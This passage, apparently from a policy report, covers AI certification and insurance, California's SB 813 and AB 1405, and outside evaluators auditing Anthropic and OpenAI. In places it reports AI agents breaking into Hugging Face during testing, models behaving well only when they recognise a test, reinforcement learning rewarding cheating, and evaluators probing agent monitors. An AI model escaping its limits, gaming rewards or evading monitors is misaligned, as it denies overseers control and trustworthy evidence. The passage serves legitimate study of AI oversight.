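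A developer may also learn to block the attacks in the test without becoming much better at blocking new ones. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz cited a study in which human attackers got past every defence they faced. Kvist replied that AIUC adds new attacks each quarter. He conceded that no tester can try everything, and said the market decides how much testing is worth paying for. That fairly describes computer security in general, but the market will produce too little testing if the victims are people who never bought the agent.

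None of this measures actual losses. The first insurance policy tied to AIUC-1 went live only in February 2026, so insurers have had little time to collect claims data. For small losses, they could have useful evidence fairly soon. Suppose 10% of uncertified developers have a claim each year, and certification cuts that to 5%. With 100 developers in each group, the certified group would have fewer claims in about eight years out of nine, so a few years of records should be enough to show the difference.

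If only certified developers can buy the policy, AIUC's insurers will have no claims records for uncertified ones. The insurers could instead check whether developers with poor test results later have more claims than those with good results. This would show whether the tests predict losses, which is what insurers most need to know when they set prices. They could learn more by recording each developer's results before and after it made the fixes. Uninsured companies could also contribute data if they had to report their incidents.

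### How far insurance depends on the certificate

A developer needs the certificate to qualify for AIUC's policies. In the ElevenLabs announcement, Kvist says that leading insurers offer AI-specific cover "to those who earn it". A developer that fails can still seek cover from other insurers, such as Armilla or Munich Re, or rely on its ordinary business policy if that doesn't exclude AI.

It is harder to tell how much a better result lowers the premium. Dattani says that failing to meet a requirement would affect the price, as reckless driving does in car insurance, but he gives no figures. The saving may not cover the cost of certification. If certification costs $100,000 a year and the policy costs $150,000, even a 50% discount would save only $75,000.

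For many developers the bigger reward is probably a sale. Banks and technology companies ask for the AIUC-1 report before they buy an agent, Dattani says. Labenz recalls that the founder of Tasklet, an agent start-up, wanted insurance mainly to show it to potential customers. Not everyone was convinced at the start, since other founders had mixed reactions when AIUC launched, according to Konrad (2025), in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*

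Sales can motivate developers just as insurance premiums can, but a premium that depended on test results would give a developer a reason to keep improving after passing. A buyer who only asks whether the developer has a certificate, as with SOC 2 reports, gives it no such reason.

### One company in several roles

Zeltser considers AIUC's combination of roles the most important weakness of the scheme. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance that depends on it. By contrast, firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 are accredited by a separate body. An AIUC-1 auditor that thought AIUC's tests were too easy would have to criticise the organisation that accredits it. The developer chooses the auditor, which gives the auditor a second reason not to raise problems.

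Because AIUC also helps with repairs, it may be reluctant to report that a fix it recommended, such as a filter, doesn't work. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an independent assessor, not as a consultant, but this doesn't make the technical tests independent, because AIUC runs them.

Labenz and Zeltser compare the arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before 2008. The founders reply that those agencies lost nothing directly when their ratings proved wrong, whereas AIUC will lose money when it is wrong. AIUC doesn't pay claims from its own funds. It planned to become a "managing general agent", a firm that designs and sells policies for established insurers, with its pay tied to the insurers' profit on those policies. Dattani says AIUC would earn little or nothing after large losses, and Kvist adds that insurers would stop working with it.

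The strength of this reply depends on the contract. Suppose the developer of a weak agent would pay AIUC $60,000 for certification and buy a $5m policy for $150,000. The agent has a 10% chance of causing a full $5m claim, so the insurer expects to lose $350,000 on the policy. AIUC gets 20% of the insurer's profits.

- If AIUC's share depends on each policy separately, it gets $30,000 in a year without a claim and nothing in a year with one. On average it makes $60,000 + 0.9 × $30,000 = $87,000 by passing the weak agent.
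- If its share depends on all the policies together, and the others are profitable enough, the bad policy reduces that share by 20% of $350,000, or $70,000. AIUC loses $10,000 on average by passing the agent, so it should refuse.

Pooling the profits therefore makes the founders' argument much stronger. But it doesn't help if the developer buys only the certificate, because AIUC then collects its fee and risks only its reputation. Pooling also stops working if a flaw in a popular model has already wiped out the year's profits, because further claims then cost AIUC nothing unless the insurers leave.

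The insurers who pay the claims have the best reason to check AIUC's work. They could pay another firm to repeat a fifth of the tests without warning, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and to try some attacks of its own. This would cost far less than setting up a second AIUC, and buyers could see from the results whether the first tests were honest and thorough.

### Risks of frontier models

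AIUC-1 certifies a particular agent in use, such as the refund agent, not the general-purpose model behind it. Kvist and Dattani believe their approach could also work for such models and for data centres, but say data centres would need a separate standard.

Certification under the standard also comes too late to prevent some of the worst accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before there was a finished product to certify. An audit for that danger would have to examine the developer's test environments and its ability to stop an agent that escapes. Other dangers have just as little to do with a customer-service agent, such as a thief copying a frontier model or a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test.

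The society controls cover some serious misuse, including help with cyberattacks. They were among the most contentious parts of the standard, because a company buying an agent may not care much whether the agent could help somebody attack a stranger. Kvist says AIUC included them partly because one terrible incident could damage the whole industry. He also wanted to keep the checks affordable. Such checks are sensible for a coding assistant, but they wouldn't be enough for the model that powers it.

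Kvist hopes to win insurers' confidence gradually, starting with cover for losses in the millions and eventually reaching tens of billions. For the largest losses, he points to nuclear power, where the law caps operators' liability. Insurers may learn a lot about refund fraud and leaked data from the early steps, but a good record on those will be of little use in judging a model that could help create a virus.

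AIUC would also have a conflict of interest if it wrote a standard for frontier models, because Anthropic would be among the first companies that needed to pass it. Mann invested in AIUC, Kvist used to work at Anthropic, and Anthropic's deputy security chief has helped to shape AIUC-1. Their expertise probably improved AIUC-1 as a standard for customer-service agents.

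## California's SB 813 and the idea of licensed private regulators

No public body has to approve AIUC's standard or its auditors. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want governments to license private bodies to oversee AI, hold those bodies to public goals, and require companies to hire them. California's legislature worked on a related idea for about a year and a half and passed SB 813 in 2026. The law lets the state approve private AI assessors but doesn't require anyone to use them.

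### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that legislatures and agencies trying to regulate AI struggle to turn broad aims into technical requirements, so they leave the details to private standards bodies. Those bodies end up making political decisions without answering to voters. Engineers can list ways to measure bias in a hiring tool, for example, but legislators, judges and juries should decide how much unequal treatment to allow.

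Their proposal divides the work differently:

1. The government fixes the outcome. This can be a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions that a system may approve, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The government licenses several, so that they compete.
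3. The law requires each company in the field to buy oversight from one of them. That regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations.
4. The government audits the regulators and withdraws the licence of any that is too lax.

For the refund agent, the government might require that no more than one in a thousand fraudulent requests succeed. One regulator might test the agent with new tricks every day, while another might use its own AI to search the payment records for fraud. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will encourage investment in such tools, which they think governments are unlikely to build. A regulator could also hold licences in many countries, which would spread good methods without a treaty.

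The scheme needs a measurable outcome. One Chinese standard already requires chatbots to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions, and no more than 5% of a set they should answer. Fraud losses are also easy to count. But a government can't wait for an epidemic before deciding whether a regulator has been too lax about models that could help someone make a virus. It would have to rely on test results, so the quality of the tests would matter as much as the target.

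Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every problem. They cite riverboat boilers as a case where private engineers could write the standards without democratic oversight, since everyone agreed on the need to prevent explosions. Even so, Congress had to send inspectors to the boats.

### Paying regulators to be strict

Critics fear a race to the bottom in which companies choose the most lenient regulators, much as SOC 2 clients can choose undemanding auditors. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, says that private regulators shouldn't compete on how well they achieve public goals. The government has to prevent such competition, but it can't easily see how hard each regulator is working.

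In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory to study how a government could reward good regulators. Their model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. Reckless companies finish their products sooner than careful ones but risk a disaster. A good regulator spends one unit more than a bad one and, in the main example, has a 60% chance of catching a reckless company. A bad regulator never catches any. Companies can see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how to behave.

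The important case is a company that behaves safely only under a good regulator. Suppose the government has 1.2 units to spend on each regulator:

| What the government pays for | Good regulator's profit | Bad regulator's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part, whatever happens | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Catching a reckless company (a "bounty") | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Taking part, but the regulator loses the money if it misses a reckless company (a "vigilant" incentive) | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0 |

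The bounty fails because a good regulator deters its companies from behaving badly and then has nobody to catch. Regulators learn to save the money they would spend on being good, and companies become reckless again. Under the vigilant incentive, a regulator is paid for deterring bad behaviour, so being good is more profitable as long as the payment exceeds its extra cost, which is one unit here.

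Bova and colleagues then let regulators and companies copy their more successful peers over time. Many, but not all, regulators became good under the vigilant incentive. Once companies are used to behaving safely, a regulator can cut its costs without losing the payment, and recklessness gradually returns. Larger payments produce more good regulators but also slow down products that pose little danger. In the model, a regulatory market balanced these concerns better than direct government regulation.

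These results come from equations rather than from real regulators, and they assume that the government can discover reckless companies its regulators missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government would need a strong monitoring capacity of its own. Their calculations also match companies with regulators, so companies can't shop for a lenient one. If leniency brought in extra clients worth 0.5 units, the vigilant payment would have to exceed 1.5. The model therefore identifies a good way to pay regulators, but it doesn't show that a government could stop the race to the bottom. Weil's rival proposal, compulsory insurance, wouldn't need such payments.

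### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

The policy analyst Dean Ball's version, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would reward participating developers with a safe harbour from tort claims when users misuse their models. If a criminal used a participating developer's model to write software that shut down a hospital, the hospital couldn't recover its losses from the developer. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, so OpenAI would probably have had no protection when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Participating developers would still have to obey civil rights, consumer protection and environmental laws.

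Ball also suggests weaker forms of protection. The safe harbour could apply only to harms below a certain size, such as $500m of property damage. Or a court could presume that the developer wasn't liable and let the victim try to prove otherwise.

Full protection would be a powerful reward. If the 1% yearly chance of a $500m loss in the earlier example came entirely from misuse, the safe harbour would save the developer an expected $5m a year. If the private regulator insisted on the $2m safeguard, the developer would gladly pay for it, and the expected harm would fall to $2.5m. If the regulator failed to require the safeguard, the developer would have no financial reason to add it, and victims would bear the full expected loss of $5m. The regulator's rules would have to replace the caution that lawsuits now encourage.

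### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In March its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for certifying AI. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the bill.

The March version of SB 813 would have required California's Attorney General to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", or MROs, to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the victim's allegations are true. Anyone sued over an injury or property damage would only have to show that the AI had a valid certificate at the time, unless the misconduct was intentional.

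The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this "near total immunity". That is a fair description of its effect, although its legal form was a defence. It would have protected both the developers of certified AI and the businesses that used it. In the analysis's example, a company notices serious faults in its certified self-driving cars but keeps them on the road, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family couldn't sue the company or the developer for negligence. Businesses would also have a reason not to look for faults, because knowing about them might help to prove intent.

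The Attorney General would have had little control over the certifiers (MROs). He would have had to designate at least one, could not have changed its plan, and would have received the certifier's own audit of its independence from industry. Fathom, which was campaigning for the bill and hoped to become an MRO, told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified and that it was one of them.

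In late April McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, which only developers could use. Courts would assume that the developer of a certified product had been careful unless they accepted evidence to the contrary. This would have protected developers much less than the original defence, because anyone suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. The bill stalled in the Senate's spending committee in May.

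The January 2026 version dropped the presumption, replaced the Attorney General with a new state commission, and renamed the private certifiers independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) still warns that the presumption could burden the courts, but that warning applies to the previous version.

*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains the two tiers of standards added to the bill in June. Ordinary auditors would use a minimum standard to check whether an AI system complied with state law, while IVOs would use an advanced standard to check whether it went substantially further and followed the best current practice. The seven commissioners would include people from a large and a small AI business, an academic, and representatives of workers and civil society.

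Amendments in August removed the commission and the two tiers. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Assembly then passed the bill 67 to 6, and no senator voted against the final text. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

| Version | Who would approve the private bodies | Effect of their work in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A certificate defeats most claims for injury or property damage |
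| May 2025 | Attorney General | The court presumes that a certified product's developer took care |
| January 2026 | State commission | No special effect |
| July 2026 | State commission, with two tiers of standards | An audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The same as in July |

### Who supported and opposed the bills

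Consumer groups opposed the 2025 bill because of its legal shield. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing businesses, pointed out that courts can already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of reasonable care. They argued that victims shouldn't lose their rights because a developer followed a bad one. Other campaigners imagined a certified armed drone accidentally shooting down an airliner, leaving the victims' families unable to sue its developer. They also objected to giving public authority to private bodies under rules they considered vague.

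Business groups opposed the bill for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the Attorney General had the technical expertise to choose certifiers and complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred to build on international standards and feared that the certifiers would exclude people from industry.

Fathom argued that IVOs could adapt as the technology changed. It compared them to LEED, a private scheme for certifying green buildings, and to FASB, the private board that writes American accounting standards. FASB is a weaker precedent for a voluntary scheme than it seems, because federal regulators require listed companies to follow its standards.

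By July 2026, after the liability shield had been removed from the bill, its registered opponents in the Assembly were all business groups. Supporters included the Alliance for Secure AI, Oakland Privacy, the philanthropic Omidyar Network and Eticas, an audit firm that had studied New York's hiring audits and could gain work from the law.

The Chamber now argued that seven commissioners couldn't understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. This would be a reasonable objection if the commissioners had to write everything themselves, but the bill let them draw on existing standards and also required working groups. Europe's experience shows that large committees can be slow, too. TechNet added that Ohio and Connecticut were developing similar schemes, so companies might have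 to meet several incompatible sets of rules.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, a companion to McNerney's bill, regulates the auditors themselves. Business groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked a complete set of audit procedures, strong rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records a similar complaint from the Business Software Alliance, which preferred that companies carry out impact assessments.

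The description was largely accurate, as the miscalculated ratios in New York's hiring audits showed. It was a better argument against requiring audits immediately than against AB 1405, which tried to supply some of the missing rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise concluded from the complaints that California lacked a framework for deciding who may audit AI and how.

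### What the two laws require

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for becoming an IVO. An applicant must show that it is competent and describe the tests and measurements it wants to use. The agency will consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough experts and remains independent of its clients. A client may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

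The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs over matters such as false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. Before settling the criteria, it has to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors but a narrower kind of work. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without joining a state registry. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A late-August amendment to SB 813 adopted the same definition, replacing one based on whether the AI itself met minimum requirements for safety and reliability. California will therefore register compliance auditors, while IVOs are supposed to have the skills for safety audits.

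CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out what registered auditors must do:

- They must follow recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and tell the state which standards they use.
- They can't have interests that would compromise their independence, or audit a system that they helped to design or run.
- Staff can't seek a job with the client during the audit, or audit work for which they were responsible at the client in the previous 12 months.
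- Each report must explain what the auditor couldn't examine, including gaps in access or evidence.
- Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and can't punish employees who report misconduct to the authorities.

The state can remove an auditor that breaks these rules, after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own professional standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplication, but the copied SOC 2 reports suggest that buyers shouldn't be too reassured by an accountant's license. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law lets them start negotiating a job there as soon as the audit ends.

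The rule against auditing one's own work would be awkward for a company like AIUC, which helps developers repair their agents and then tests them. But the rule probably won't apply to most AIUC-1 certificates, because they aren't meant to check compliance with California law.

Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5m to $10m a year. If 100 auditors had to split that cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which could drive out small firms.

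### What remains of the regulatory market

California's SB 813 keeps the licensing of private bodies but omits most of the features that were supposed to make it effective. It sets no required outcome, such as a maximum rate of successful fraud. Each IVO proposes its own methods, and the agency decides whether the IVO is qualified. Under an explicit provision of the law, no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California.

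It also doesn't protect developers from liability. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause doesn't say that an IVO must have carried out the audit. Courts could already consider evidence of this kind, so the refund agent's developer would gain little from the clause.

The developer would still choose and pay the IVO. The law gives the IVO no right to see the model, the logs or the test environments, so its access would depend on the contract. The law also wouldn't require the developer to fix the agent, publish the result or tell the state after a bad finding. A buyer could still demand any of these things.

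The threat of losing its designation could discipline an IVO much as Bova's vigilant incentive would. Suppose an IVO could save $200,000 a year by running weaker tests, and its designation is worth $2m in future profits. Weaker tests would be profitable unless the IVO expected at least a 10% chance each year of losing the designation as a result. The agency may find it hard to create that much risk. IVOs must report every year on their methods, funding and governance, but not on their findings or on how often the systems they approved later caused harm. The law doesn't require the agency to repeat their tests.

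### Why a developer might hire an IVO anyway

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses quotes TechNet's complaint that the January version "lacks clear incentives", and the final law doesn't add any strong ones. The most direct benefit to a developer is evidence it can use in court. If the developer in the worked example would be certain to lose the $500m lawsuit without an audit, its expected loss is $5m, and a $0.2m audit would pay for itself by cutting that loss by 4%. But the victim's lawyers may also obtain the report. A developer that learned its agent paid one fraudulent request in twenty, and then sold it unchanged, could be worse off than if it had never had the audit. The law therefore appeals most to developers that already expect a good result or intend to fix what the IVO finds.

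Customers and insurers could provide a stronger reason. The shops might trust a state-vetted assessor more than one accredited by AIUC, even though the state must publish a statement that it doesn't endorse any AI system. An insurer could offer a lower premium for a good assessment without having to vet every audit firm itself. As with SOC 2 reports, though, this would reward careful developers only if customers and insurers read the results.

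The state could also encourage assessments through its own purchases. The January version directed the commission to advise public bodies that buy AI, using standards developed through IVOs. The enacted law doesn't direct those bodies to prefer assessed products, but they could still ask for an assessment in their contracts.

Finally, a later law could make audits compulsory, as Illinois lawmakers have voted to do for large frontier developers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that California's laws were a first step towards more "required or expected audits". OpenAI welcomed the laws but said it would prefer a federal requirement. Some developers might hire an IVO early to prepare for such a rule or to influence it. Others can reasonably wait, since California doesn't have to finish its criteria until 2028 and may not have designated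 any IVOs by then.

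## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

California may have no licensed assessors until 2028, but Anthropic and OpenAI have already let outsiders test unreleased models, read internal documents and question staff. Private contracts set the terms. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has the deepest access of any outsider.

### Checking an argument

Suppose a developer uses a system to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. An evaluator would confirm that the system is running, then try to get a forbidden action past it. Even if the system caught the action, the evaluator would ask why the developer expects it to catch the next one.

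Much of METR's work consists of testing such explanations. Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it uses test results and other evidence to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the February 2026 report, it argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing one by automating research. Anthropic also showed METR unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, though the risk could still have been low.

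In May, METR (2026) published two versions of this review. The second covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the report, but kept the criticism. An appendix explained how the two versions differed, so readers could see what had changed after the company responded. They usually can't when an auditor and a client settle their differences before publication.

METR had also run a broader pilot that winter, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the risk from AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR could not give the same assurance about a later report on Anthropic.

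According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessments are meant to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them, and to protect against blind spots. But confirmation is worth little unless the evaluator could also have published a disagreement.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, which are meant to reflect the difference between evaluators having three weeks with a model and spending several months inside a company. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), their paper is the founding framework of AVERI, an organisation that launched the same month under Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research.

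The paper defines a frontier AI audit as one in which the auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit should consider the whole company, including models that only employees use, protection against theft, and how managers decide whether to release a model. An auditor who tested only public products could miss a more dangerous model used inside the company.

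| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
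| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; decision records; staff in several departments | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff, with constant automated monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
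| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus checks on the computer chips and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

The assurance levels measure an auditor's confidence in its findings, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

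Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. They estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1m or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits could cost several million dollars a year, but nobody can provide them yet. An AAL-3 auditor would have to account for the developer's computing power well enough to rule out a large secret training run. An AAL-4 audit would also have to satisfy a reader who assumes the company is cheating, such as one government checking another's compliance with an AI agreement. They suggest that both levels might be ready during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

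Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company helped write the paper, and all four organisations could gain work or influence if audits spread. Their judgement that the two highest levels are out of reach is more credible because it limits what these organisations can offer.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is 186 pages long. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide posted on the forum LessWrong, lists the report's three subjects as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low.

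METR published its response, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi summarizes the review as questioning the method but affirming the conclusion.

But the two groups of researchers had different reasons for that conclusion. METR relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or its training to make the models behave well. That reason will stop holding as the models improve. Two weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

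METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong practical argument for showing evaluators confidential material, since someone with only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

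METR also wasn't confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the methods never raise false alarms. If the methods would detect a high risk 90% of the time, a reassuring result lowers the reader's estimate to about 1%. If they would detect it only half the time, the estimate falls to about 5%. The public result looks the same in both cases, so readers also need the evaluator's opinion of the methods.

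### Anthropic's pledge and the Accenture contract

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies to verify a slowdown. Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have the right to publish and about as much access as the company's own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access.

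Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1bn over five years to build capacity for this work. That averages at least $200m a year each, while Brundage and colleagues expect a top-level audit to cost a few million dollars. The investment isn't only for audits of Anthropic, however.

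Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. It said this was necessary because the work was urgent, but that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The contract is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can hire other evaluators, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports.

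On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that evaluators shouldn't belong to frontier developers, receive payment that depends on their findings, or have other significant business with the developers. Accenture fails the last condition. In 2025 it agreed to help companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models, with 30,000 people to be trained on them, and it sells a security product that runs on Claude. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*, Accenture also expected its work with partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double within a year. A harsh evaluation could put that income at risk, as well as the evaluation contract.

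METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It relies on donations, but developers give it free access to models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among the critics who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator can still fear losing access, a risk Brundage and colleagues warn about even where payment doesn't depend on the result.

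### What METR may see and publish at Anthropic

METR's own embedded team started work in October. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as exceptions.

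Anthropic withholds the architecture for fear of leaks, since the evaluators may also work with its rivals. It says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter to an assessment. METR also keeps the team's work separate, so even its researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes both arrangements.

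METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

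METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons on this basis.
- Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
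- The third tier adds employee-like access.

In September, Anthropic promised that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. A month later, it said that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR, including Accenture, were at an early stage and came with more limited rights.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise, enough access, the freedom to publish, and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially. SecureBio can't yet publish freely, though Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

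### Short visits to OpenAI

OpenAI tried embedded evaluation before the September pledges. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used computers that never left the premises.

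OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI told them it had fixed the faults affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

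That summer OpenAI also let outsiders investigate the incident in which its AI agents reached outside systems during testing. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI didn't pay METR a fee, because METR accepts no pay for its work. The evaluators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

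In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi counts the dismissals among the signs of deeper cultural problems at the company. In a later article, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he writes that all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the July incident. He leaves open whether the stated reason justified dismissing them.

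If the three employees gave away secrets that OpenAI was entitled to protect, the company needs clearer rules on what employees may tell evaluators. If OpenAI punished them for being candid, the damage is worse. Either way, other employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that week, even though Altman had promised them employee-like access.

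### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, the day California sued the company. OpenAI said the agreements would support its commitment to independent assessments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Evaluator | What it will study | Access | Important limits |
|---|---|---|---|
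| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its own tests missed | Versions of the model saved during training, with training and monitoring records | Covers one training run |
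| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, tests and results | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What a model's inner workings reveal about problems in training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, so it can also reward cheating that looks like success. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a much broader survey. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to examine how test results affect decisions to release a model.

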